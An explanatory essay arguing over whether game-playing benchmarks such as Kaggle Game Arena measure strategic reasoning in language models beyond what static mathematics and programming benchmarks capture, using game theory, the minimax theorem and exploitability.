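# What strategic games test in language models that mathematics and programming benchmarks do not

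## Static benchmarks, games and strategic reasoning

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Researchers and developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a benchmark's tasks exist only for evaluation and should stay out of the training data. The best-known benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Nearly all of these are static, meaning that the scoring rule is fixed in advance and no other agent's actions can change a score. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also had models play games such as chess and poker, often against other models. Some researchers argue that games test something static benchmarks do not.

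### Scoring an answer against a key

A typical mathematics item pairs a problem with a stored answer. The model may write pages of working, but a script checks only whether its final answer matches the stored one. Proofs can't be graded this way, because a theorem can have many proofs and no answer key could list them all. Some benchmarks therefore require proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program called a proof checker can verify every step and accept or reject the proof.

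Programming benchmarks use tests to grade answers. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives a project's code and a description of something that needs fixing, and edits the code. The evaluator then runs unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. The model does not see these tests while it works, and sometimes they are wrong. In a case from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the example in the prompt had one leading space where the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the prompt would fail. Faulty tests like these still serve as an answer key, and the benchmark's maintainers can correct them once for all later models.

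Saturation is harder to repair. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get a ratio R, then compute an index, exp(−R²). An index near 1 means the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. Their formula treats a test of n items as if it had only √n, to stop very large tests from dominating. On a 400-item test, a leader at 90% and a fifth-placed model at 88% give an index of about 0.96. If the fifth-placed model scores 75% instead, the index is about 0.20.

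Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The index measures only how close together the top models' scores are, so a benchmark on which five top models all scored 20% would also have a high index. They call this stagnation, since a better kind of model might still spread the scores out again.

Contamination is the presence of test material, or of well-known solutions to it, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts not only verbatim copies but also paraphrases, translations, teaching materials and blog posts that walk through a solution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports a clear case in one of the company's own models. While working on a SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from a project's release notes that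 the hidden tests checked but the task description never mentioned. In the same post, OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer suitable for measuring progress at the frontier.

The loosest definition of contamination matters most for games. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts a model as contaminated if its training data merely come from the same distribution as the test, as when a developer trains on one half of a benchmark and tests on the other. By that standard, any model trained on a large archive of chess games is contaminated for chess, even if none of those positions comes up again when it is tested.

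Contamination can make a benchmark saturate early by raising scores without raising skill, so *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats contamination and saturation as related but distinct. A benchmark can also saturate without contamination, when models have learned to do the task.

### What makes something a game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which two or more decision-makers, called players, choose among actions, and the result for each player depends on what all of them choose. Each player's result is a number, called the payoff, which the player tries to maximize. Chess, poker and bargaining are all games in this sense.

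In chess, the actions are the legal moves, and the payoff is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Chess is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. (The payoffs add up to 1, but subtracting ½ from each player's payoff makes the total 0 without changing either player's preferences.) Both players see the whole board, so chess is also a game of perfect information.

A strategy specifies what a player does, possibly at random, in every situation the game can reach. A full strategy for chess is too long for anyone to write out, but a language model has one implicitly, because in any position it produces each move with some probability.

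Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common poker variant in this field, gives each of two players two private cards, and both share five public ones. The players fold, check, call, bet or raise, and the payoff is the chips won or lost. The game is again zero-sum, but it has imperfect information because neither player can see the other's private cards. A player who bets only with strong cards reveals them by betting, so a sensible strategy sometimes bets weak hands, choosing at random when to do so.

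For bargaining, take the version that Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, use for language models. Two players divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each has private values for the items, and they take turns to propose a split until one accepts or time runs out, in which case both get nothing. Leave out the basketballs and suppose there are two books and two hats. One player values a book at 4 and a hat at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. An even split gives each of them 5. If one takes both books and the other both hats, each gets 8. If the talks fail, each gets 0. One player's gain need not be the other's loss, so bargaining is not zero-sum. It does have imperfect information, and a player who lets on that hats are worth little to them may find that giving up a hat no longer buys much. (Some of the literature speaks of complete and incomplete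 information where this distinction is between perfect and imperfect. Game theorists separate the two pairs of terms, but for present purposes little hangs on it.)

### Strategic reasoning, planning and reasoning in general

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by working out what other decision-makers will do, knowing that they may be doing the same. It differs from planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Planning a delivery route can be very hard, and traffic may be unpredictable, but other drivers don't choose their routes based on what they expect the delivery driver to do.

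Some tests that look like games mainly require planning. ARC-AGI-3's environments resemble small video games with unexplained rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the task as perceiving, exploring, planning and acting over long horizons, none of which requires an opponent.

General reasoning is broader than planning or strategic reasoning. It means drawing sound conclusions from the available information, as in proving a lemma or finding a bug. A good poker player does all three. Working out the odds of completing a flush is general reasoning, and thinking ahead to the next betting round is planning. Strategic reasoning is working out what an opponent's raise reveals about their cards, given that the opponent knew the player would try to read it. This makes benchmarks hard to design, because the final chip count combines all three skills, and a model can win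 a lot of chips from a weak opponent through arithmetic alone.

A chess player faces another decision-maker, but can often play adequately by assuming the opponent's best reply and calculating from there, almost as in a puzzle.

### Early game benchmarks

In *GTBENCH*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models play ten games, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They argued that game-theoretic tasks are "unique and necessary" for evaluating reasoning because they involve "pure logic and strategic reasoning" without backgrounds or character roles. In a role-playing game, by contrast, a model that reasons badly might still do well because it writes fluently.

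GPT-4 and its contemporaries were competitive in games with chance or hidden information, but in games with neither, they almost always lost to Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that picks moves by simulating many continuations. Those models are long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

In *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) defined strategic reasoning as "optimising for an objective in the face of possibly divergent interests of others", and argued that suites of tasks without other agents do not reflect it. They chose nine games for which they knew of no published strategy guide or dedicated strategy forum, so that a model could not simply recall good advice. However, GPT-4 already knew the games and their rules, and they could not tell whether it had also read advice on how to win. The human baseline rated highest overall. GPT-4 without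 special prompting rated below an agent that chose its moves at random, mostly because it lost every match of one game, *Sea Battle*.

### Kaggle Game Arena

The largest effort of this kind is Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, a data science competition platform that Google bought in 2017. Google therefore owns the platform on which its own Gemini models compete, though anyone can inspect the code. Virtualization Review's *Google's Kaggle Game Arena* (2025) reported that Google announced the arena on 4 August 2025 and opened it the next day with a chess knockout between eight models.

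Models play each other through a harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, reads its move and handles errors. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the platform's technical report, describes a text-only harness. At each turn the model receives a description of the current state and the history so far, and must return one action in a set format. In chess, it receives the position in standard notation and a list of the moves played, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the harness reports only that the move is invalid. The model gets three more attempts and loses the game if all of them fail.

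Every model plays every other model. According to the launch post, each pair would play more than a hundred matches, but the technical report gives 40 per pair for chess, with each model playing White in half of them.

Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that real-world decisions are rarely made with the perfect information available in chess. In the arena's version of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The others must identify them through discussion and vote them out, while the werewolves lie and eliminate other players at night. The players talk in ordinary language, which Duan and colleagues had wanted to keep out of their tests.

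By November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues were running 39 models from four companies on the platform, in a suite of ten games that did not include Werewolf. Five are board games in which both players see the whole board: chess, checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes, and Lines of Action. Poker, bargaining and Dark Hex, a board game that hides the opponent's stones, are games of imperfect information. In the last two, a word-association game and the Coin Game, two copies of the same model play as a team.

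### Two claims in one argument

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the arena's launch post of August 2025, gives two reasons for testing models on games. The practical reason is that benchmarks reveal less as scores approach 100%, and it is hard to know whether models are "actually solving problems or just remembering answers they've already seen". The other is that games make models show "strategic reasoning, long-term planning and dynamic adaptation against an intelligent opponent".

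The technical report states that players must "make strategic decisions based on opponents' decisions", and that games are "less subject to saturation" because they change as the models playing them improve. Costarelli and colleagues had already joined these claims, writing that a strategic reasoning benchmark, being "inherently multi-agent, would be difficult to saturate".

A benchmark can get harder as the competition improves without testing reasoning about an opponent, and the reverse is also possible. In Game Arena's Coin Game, two teams collect coins on separate boards, and nothing one team does affects the other's board. The comparison is head to head and gets harder as the competition improves, but players have only a teammate to reason about. Mathematics could be tested the same way by having two models race through fresh problems and counting wins.

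New problems also counter memorisation, even without competition between players. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps collecting problems from programming contest sites, so that evaluators can test a model only on those published after its training data end. Keeping the test set private is another common defence. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample included only four private ones.

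A benchmark about strategic play can also be static. PokerBench, which the technical report mentions among earlier work, is a collection of 11,000 poker situations with precomputed solutions. Models can memorise it or reach the maximum score, as with any static benchmark. Plomecka and colleagues warn that even a benchmark based on live play "can go stale" if it is run only once.

Evidence that games stay useful for longer than fixed question sets would not show that they measure a different ability. The launch post also presents games as "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence", which is in tension with the idea that they measure something separate, because the more closely a game score tracks general problem-solving, the less information it gives about any other ability. What the games are said to test also varies. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list the main demands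 of their first three games: belief updating and risk for poker, deception and social inference for Werewolf, and planning and search for chess, the game the arena opened with.

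## Why the best move depends on the opponent

The claim that games test a separate ability rests on an argument that its supporters rarely write out in full. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, give the half about static benchmarks, on which a model "observes a fixed input, produces an answer, and is scored in isolation". He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, give the half about games, where the outcome depends on the strategies of all the players together and the other players don't stay the same. Joined up, the argument has six steps:

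1. The scoring rule of a static item does not depend on what any other agent does.
2. A player's payoff in a game depends on every player's actions.
3. So the best action changes with the opponent's strategy.
4. Opponents also reason about the player, and change what they do.
5. So playing well requires predicting other reasoners.
6. So a game score measures the ability to predict them.

Steps 1 and 2 are nearly definitions, and step 4 is a factual claim about a benchmark's opponents. Steps 3, 5 and 6 are inferences, and each fails in some games.

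### Scores, payoffs and best responses

On a static benchmark item x, such as a mathematics problem, a model's answer a receives the score s(x, a). Once the benchmark's designers have fixed x and the scoring rule s, only a can change the score. The best answer is whichever a maximizes s(x, a), and it is the same for every model.

In a two-player game the payoff is u(a, b), where b is the opponent's action. The player controls only a, and often has to choose it without knowing b. If the opponent takes each action b with probability q(b), the expected payoff of a is

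U(a, q) = Σ q(b) · u(a, b), summed over all the opponent's actions b.

This is the average payoff against the opponent's possible actions, weighted by how often the opponent takes each one. A best response to q is an action, or a mixture of actions, that maximizes this average. In a longer game, a and b stand for whole strategies, but the definition is the same. A best response is always defined relative to a particular strategy of the opponent's.

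In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock 90% of the time and paper and scissors 5% each. Paper then scores 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.85 a round on average. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.85, so paper is the best response and should gain about 85 points over 100 rounds. If the opponent then notices and switches to scissors, a player who sticks with paper loses 1 point a round, and the whole gain is gone after 85 more rounds. The best response is now rock, which averaged 0 before, although the rules and scoring have not changed.

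More generally, if the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities R, P and S, then rock earns S − P on average, paper earns R − S and scissors earns P − R. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive. A player who knows the probabilities can therefore profit from any opponent who favours some moves over others. The player's choice makes no difference only when the opponent plays all three moves equally often, which is the game's equilibrium strategy. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) put language models through a rock-paper-scissors experiment designed for people and recorded how often they chose each move, which is the information an opponent would need to exploit them.

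John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical formulation in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Early in their book, they compare Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with someone who has to trade with other people. Crusoe tries to satisfy his wants as fully as he can with the goods he has. This may be hard to calculate, but it is an ordinary maximisation problem, because he controls everything that affects the result except things like the weather. Those follow statistical laws, so he can assign them probabilities and average over the possible outcomes.

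A trader also wants the best result, but controls only some of the variables that determine it. Other people control the rest, and each of them is trying to maximise something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that the trader cannot treat these people as Crusoe treats the weather, because their actions depend partly on what they expect the trader to do. They also thought that adding another participant would fundamentally change Crusoe's problem, whereas adding variables would only make it harder. By that standard, even a very difficult mathematics problem is the same kind of problem as Crusoe's, because it involves no other participant.

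### Cases near the boundary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same distinction with a traveller who must choose between three bridges. One is safe, one has a 10% chance of a fatal rockfall, and one has cobras that strike 20% of the time. The traveller can work out these risks by studying the rocks and snakes, because being watched doesn't change how they behave. In a second version, the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer waits at one of the bridges. The safe bridge is now the obvious place to wait, so the traveller has a reason to avoid it, but the pursuer can work that out too, and so on. All three dangers are uncertain, but only the pursuer acts on a guess about what the traveller will do. Several kinds of test could seem to involve either kind of uncertainty.

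The answer to an open mathematical problem doesn't depend on what anyone does, even though nobody knows it yet. The invariant subspace problem, which was open for decades, asks roughly whether every bounded linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that Anthropic had posted a counterexample and that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version of it. The answer is no, and that was true before anyone found the counterexample. Two teams racing to solve such a problem compete for credit, but neither can make the other's correct proof wrong.

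Adding new problems to a benchmark every month doesn't change how an answer to a given problem is scored. If the maintainers pick problems that current models fail, they are responding to the models, and one could say that they and the models' developers are playing a slow game with each other. But a model taking this month's test is not a player in that game, because nothing the maintainers do next month can make its right answer wrong.

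In an interactive puzzle such as ARC-AGI-3, the model's actions affect what it sees next. But the rules don't change, so a plan that solves the puzzle once will solve it again. If a stands for the whole plan, the score is still s(x, a), so the puzzle counts as static for this argument. Li and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for leaving out both changing environments and competing agents, but only the competing agents matter here.

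In games of pure chance, a player's payoff doesn't depend on other players' choices. Snakes and ladders has a winner, and someone could compute ratings from the results, but the players make no choices. Roulette players choose their bets, but the result depends on a random spin rather than an opponent's choice.

The dice game Pig, one of the ten games that Duan and colleagues used, is harder to classify. Under the usual rules, a player rolls a die as often as they like, then banks the sum of the rolls. Rolling a 1 ends the turn and forfeits the unbanked points. With t points at stake, another roll adds 20/6 points on average and loses t/6, so a player who just wants a high average should keep rolling until t reaches 20. But Pig is a race, so a player who is far behind should roll past 20, because a modest total will probably lose anyway. The best action therefore depends on the opponent's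 position, though there is very little reason to consider what the opponent is thinking. Duan and colleagues' table shows which of five abilities, including mathematics, each game calls for, and none is ticked for Pig.

A written exam on game theory is static because its answers are fixed in advance. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 144 types of game in which two players have two actions each and neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The model is given the payoffs and has to list every outcome from which neither player would gain by changing only their own action. There can be none, one or two of these, and the strictest score counts an answer only if it matches the stored list exactly. Qwen3-32B got 99.1% when it answered directly, deepseek-reasoner 98.8% and o3-mini 93.4%. GPT-4o got 52.1%, or 80.4% when the prompt asked it to reason step by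 step. Because the classic games are probably in the training data, Wang and colleagues also wrote five story versions of each type, but these are scored against stored answers too.

In one of these games, two friends want to meet, and each has a different favourite café. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, so the correct answer lists both and earns full marks. The format leaves out the choice a player would have to make between the cafés, and the right choice depends on where the friend is going.

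### Whether opponents reason and change

Whether a benchmark's opponents reason about the player and adapt depends on which opponents its designers choose. Duan and colleagues used one opponent that moves at random, so it does neither. Their tree-search program runs 1,000 simulations per move and can find strong replies, but it plays the same way against everyone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they used tit-for-tat, which copies the player's last move, so it responds to the player without predicting what the player will do. Only the other language models in their tests could both reason about a player and adapt.

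A language model's parameters do not change during a match, so it can adjust to an opponent only by using the text in its prompt. In Game Arena's chess matches, a model could not learn from its prompt that the same opponent had played the same opening in the last ten games.

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of models play small games for 30 rounds each. Its basic prompt gave the rules and payoffs but no record of earlier rounds, so each round was in effect a first meeting. When the prompt included earlier rounds, the estimated number of reasoning steps about the opponent rose for all six models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports many cases in which models identified the well-known strategy they were facing and adjusted to it. So step 4 can be true of games between language models if the harness shows the players enough of the earlier rounds.

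When both players reason and adapt, acting on a prediction can make it wrong, which doesn't happen in a static test. Foster and Young (2001) illustrate this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. The prizes are treats such as ice cream, so neither player knows how much the other values each outcome. Suppose B has alternated for ten rounds and tails is next. A predicts tails and therefore plays tails. If B is equally good at predicting, B expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction fails.

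Both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random, with probabilities that the other knows. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both actions are worth exactly the same to them. If the values of the prizes can fall anywhere in some range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so in every round at least one player is predicting badly. This argument assumes that the players consider only the current round. Foster and Young also prove a result for players who plan ahead. In some games, some player will never learn to predict the other, with probability 1, whatever learning rules the players use.

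The theorem applies to perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs. When the prize is one dollar and both players know it, Foster and Young find no conflict between rationality and prediction, because each player can know that the other chooses heads or tails with equal probability without knowing which will come next. Most games in language-model benchmarks have public payoffs, and the main exception is bargaining over privately valued items. The result supports the idea that reasoning opponents pose a distinct problem. It also counts against step 5, because playing well can't consist of accurate prediction in a game where nobody can predict accurately.

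### The opponent as an unknown quantity

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that it involves no new kind of problem. If the opponent's strategy q is fixed, U(a, q) depends only on a, and finding the best a is an ordinary maximisation problem. If q is fixed but unknown, the player can treat it like the bias of a coin, starting with probabilities for the possible values and updating them after every round, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

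Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out what follows when players simply assign probabilities to what the others will do. Many of game theory's standard distinctions, such as the one between zero-sum and other games, then seemed unimportant to them. Harsanyi (1982) replied that this approach ignores the useful information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

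A player who chooses rock 90% of the time and doesn't adjust after losing is a fixed opponent, and beating them takes only counting their moves. The same is true of an agent that moves at random. A benchmark made up entirely of such opponents would test estimation and optimisation, and the critic could fairly call it a static benchmark with noise.

The critic's method fails when both players use it. Foster and Young show this with an example that draws on the economist John Nachbar's work. Two players of matching pennies each assume that the other plays heads with some unknown but fixed probability, and update their estimates of it as they go. In almost every round, a player's estimate makes one side of the coin at least slightly better, so a rational player shows that side for certain. As the estimates change, the players switch between heads and tails, so neither is playing heads with a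 fixed probability. More rounds won't fix this, because each player considers only fixed probabilities when estimating what the other will do.

The natural fix is for the agent to consider more possibilities. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) combines the game and all the other players into a single environment, which turns the game back into a one-agent problem. The agent's hypotheses include the true environment only if its beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability, however small, to what the other players are really doing. The other players are choosing their best responses to their own beliefs about the agent, so the agent's hypotheses must include players who reason about it as well as it reasons about them.

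Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a set of strategies large enough to contain every strategy a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set itself. This doesn't guarantee good play, because agents that always choose the best response to their beliefs may never learn to act optimally in an unknown environment. Agents do end up close to equilibrium if they pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act as if it were true.

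Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that an agent must predict its own actions as well as those of other agents, because it is part of the world that they are trying to predict. They reject the usual approach of treating other learners as an environment that stays the same while the agent learns.

The critic can write a game as an optimisation problem, but the unknown quantity then includes what the opponent thinks the player will do, and calling that a parameter doesn't make it easier to work out. These proofs concern idealised agents with far more computing power than any real agent has, so they show what the problem requires in principle, but not how a language model handles it.

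### Where the inferences can fail

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone. In a mathematics race between two models, the result depends on both of them, but each should get as many answers right as it can, whatever the other does. More generally, if the player's payoff has the form u(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), where a is the player's action and b is the opponent's, the opponent's action changes the payoff by the same amount whatever the player does, so it never changes which action is best. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, also has a best action that doesn't depend on the other player. Step 3 holds only if at least two of the opponent's strategies call for different responses, as in rock-paper-scissors.

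Step 5 runs into a more technical objection. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, wanted a precise test of whether a way of playing takes other people's incentives into account. They describe a way of playing as a rule that takes any table of payoffs and returns a probability for each of the player's actions. The rule is strategic if it meets two conditions:

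- It is other-responsive. There are two games that differ only in the other players' payoffs, and the rule behaves differently in them.
- It is dominance-responsive. If an action is the best one in the first game whatever the others do, and in the second game some alternative always beats it, the rule does not behave identically in both.

Both conditions are deliberately weak. The first requires some attention to what others want, and the second requires some attention to one's own interests.

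Wright and Leyton-Brown contrast strategic rules with elementary ones. An elementary rule reduces each outcome to a single number, calculated from the players' payoffs, and then uses only those numbers, in any way, to choose an action. A further condition forbids encoding two payoffs in the digits of one number. For example, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad is elementary because it uses only the player's own payoffs, even though it resembles reasoning about a hostile opponent. Aiming for the outcome with the highest total payoff is also elementary, because it uses only the total. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic exactly when it is not elementary.

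Zero-sum games create the difficulty for step 5. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff is the player's own with the sign reversed, so a table of the player's payoffs also gives the opponent's. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that an elementary rule can therefore compute equilibrium play in any such game. They still call such a rule nonstrategic, because it would treat every other game as zero-sum too. A model could in principle play chess or two-player poker very well without taking the opponent's goals into account, and its wins would look no different from those of a model that does.

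In games that are not zero-sum, researchers can directly check whether a model's play depends on its opponent's payoffs by changing those payoffs while keeping the model's own the same. Bargaining is the obvious game to use. In Game Arena's version, each player's values are private, so a model could detect the change only from the offers it receives.

A player can adapt to an opponent without knowing why the opponent changed its play. Some learning rules for repeated games do nearly as well in the long run as the best single action, and Wright and Leyton-Brown note that many of them use only the player's own payoffs. A player following one of these rules would move from paper to rock after the opponent switched to scissors.

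Evidence from He and colleagues points the other way. They trained models to write down, at each turn, what the opponent meant by its last move, what the opponent expects them to do now, what they intend, and what the opponent will do next. The training rewarded the models for guesses that matched the opponent's actual reasoning and next move, and for doing well in the game. Performance rose by an average of 22.1% across several games. Because the training rewarded both, we can't tell from this figure how much of the gain came from better predictions.

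Even when predicting the opponent clearly helps a player win, a game's results may not measure how well the player predicts. In the war game that Li and colleagues built, two models command identical forces and see only part of the map. Models that reason at length did best with unlimited time but often lost to faster models when the game ran in real time, so the real-time results partly measured speed.

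Liu and colleagues give an example in which the better reasoner earns less, even without a clock. The figures they report fit these payoffs. If both players choose A, each gets −8. If both choose B, each gets 1. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player knows nothing and tosses a coin to choose. The better reasoner correctly predicts this and calculates that A would earn −1.5 on average and B 0.5, so it always chooses B. The coin-tosser therefore gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, averaging 3, while the better reasoner averages 0.5.

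Ranking players by total payoff would put the coin-tosser first. The ranking changes if each player's payoff is compared with what another player would have earned in the same position. A second coin-tosser facing the first would average −0.5 per round, so predicting the opponent added one point per round.

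## Games that do have a correct answer

According to step 3 of the argument, the best action changes with the opponent's strategy. In many well-known games, however, a program can work out how to play correctly without knowing who the opponent is. A model that plays such a game well may be doing something close to answering a mathematics question. This is a more serious problem for step 3 in some games than in others, because "correct" means something much stronger in the prisoner's dilemma than in poker.

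### Dominant actions

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore dominant, meaning that it beats every alternative whatever the other player does. In symbols, an action a is dominant if u(a, b) > u(a′, b) for every other action a′ and every action b of the opponent's. Averaging over b preserves the inequality, so a dominant action is also the only best response to any mixture q of the opponent's actions.

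A player who cares only about these payoffs has no reason to predict the opponent. A benchmark could therefore test the same thing without a second player, by giving the model the payoffs and checking its choice of the best action against an answer key.

This holds only for a single round. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, always cooperating earns 30 points and always defecting earns 14. Against someone who always defects, always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns 10. No plan is best against both opponents, because the best reply to tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and the best reply to constant defection starts by defecting. Duan and colleagues used the repeated version in their benchmark, so the objection that defection is dominant doesn't apply to it.

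### Board games with a fixed value

A chess player has no dominant strategy that anyone knows of, but every chess position has a fixed value, which follows from working backwards. Score a win for the first player as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Finished games have known scores. In any other position x, the player to move picks the best of the positions y that one move can reach, so

V(x) = max V(y) if the first player is to move, and V(x) = min V(y) if the second player is.

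Repeating this back to the start gives the value of the whole game. The method works for any game of perfect information without chance, provided the rules prevent endless play.

Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced an 89.6 GB look-up table that gives the result of every Connect Four position on the standard board, with perfect play, as a win, a draw or a loss. Computing it took 47 hours on one processor core. The first player can force a win. Checkers is a draw, but its solution is less complete because it gives each side a way to secure the draw from the opening position without valuing every other position. Chess also has a value, but nobody knows what it is, and published tables cover only endgames with up to seven pieces.

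Half of Game Arena's ten games have perfect information, so a complete answer key exists in principle for each of these five. Plomecka and colleagues list checkers and Four in a Row (Connect Four under another name) as solved, and Dots and Boxes as solved on some small boards. Chess and Lines of Action are unsolved at the sizes that the arena uses. The answer key for Four in a Row, Böck's table, would fit on a laptop. A benchmark designer could show a model thousands of positions from that game and check each of its moves against the table, without an opponent.

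Such a key would omit the practical differences between moves of equal value. In checkers, one drawing move may leave the opponent a single safe reply, while another may leave ten. A player who wants to win should prefer the first, especially against an opponent who tends to miss that kind of reply. The second player in Four in a Row starts in a lost position, where the key marks every move as a loss and the only hope is to guess where the opponent will go wrong. Knowing the opponent therefore helps in these games, at least until both players are perfect. But a player who follows the key and knows nothing about the opponent will never do worse than the value of the game.

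### The minimax theorem and exploitability

In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, so no single move is safe. The solution, as in poker, is to choose at random with the right probabilities.

Let the player choose each action a with probability p(a) and the opponent each action b with probability q(b). The player's expected payoff is

U(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · u(a, b), summed over all pairs of actions.

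Suppose that the player had to announce p, though not the move itself, before the opponent chose q. The opponent would pick whichever q made U smallest, so the most that the player could guarantee is max over p of min over q of U(p, q). If the opponent had to announce q first, the player could count on min over q of max over p. Moving second can't hurt, so the second figure is at least as large as the first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game they are equal:

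max_p min_q U(p, q) = min_q max_p U(p, q) = v.

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. If the players of rock-paper-scissors had to announce single moves, the two figures would be −1 and 1. If they announce probabilities instead, both are 0. A player who chooses moves with the right probabilities can therefore reveal those probabilities and lose nothing, as long as each move stays secret.

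Strategies p\* and q\* that achieve these guarantees form an equilibrium. Neither player gains by changing only their own strategy:

U(p\*, q\*) ≥ U(p, q\*) for every p, and U(p\*, q\*) ≤ U(p\*, q) for every q.

The exploitability of a strategy p is how far a perfect opponent could push the player below the value of the game:

e(p) = v − min_q U(p, q).

It is 0 exactly when p is an equilibrium strategy. Researchers often report an average over the players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response.

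The opponent from the previous section who plays rock 90% of the time shows how exploitability differs from winnings.

| Strategy | Average against the rock-heavy player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.85 | 1 |
| Paper half the time, otherwise a random move | 0.425 | 0.5 |
| Rock 90%, paper and scissors 5% each | 0 | 0.85 |

Uniform play never loses on average, but it also gains nothing on average against an opponent who plays mostly rock. Always playing paper gains the most against that opponent, but it also loses the most to anyone who notices and plays scissors. If the opponent is either the rock-heavy player or someone who always plays scissors, paper does better on average than uniform play only when the rock-heavy player is at least 54% likely. Deciding whether to play paper therefore requires a judgement about the opponent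 that the equilibrium doesn't provide.

Computers find equilibria for small games by self-play. In counterfactual regret minimisation, the usual method for poker, a program plays against itself and records each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy the program was using. It then chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regrets, and its average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. *StratFormer* (2026) used the method on Leduc poker, which has six cards and 936 distinct decision situations, and brought exploitability below one millionth after a million iterations. Nobody has solved heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the version in Game Arena, although programs play it better than any human.

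### Testing language models against an equilibrium

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of language models with exact equilibria. It uses a program that generates two-player zero-sum betting games with new rules, so that a model can't have memorised the solutions. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and, between betting rounds, may peek at one of the opponent's cards at a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. The generator combines betting with auctions, simultaneous moves and card swaps. It discards badly unbalanced games, such as those where one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals when both players move at random. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and from these Shadarevian and colleagues selected 50 that differed as much as possible from one another.

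Twelve models played 40,412 matches on the 50 games. Each match is a single deal, which the two models then replay with the seats swapped. The models keep no memory of earlier deals and are not told which model they are facing.

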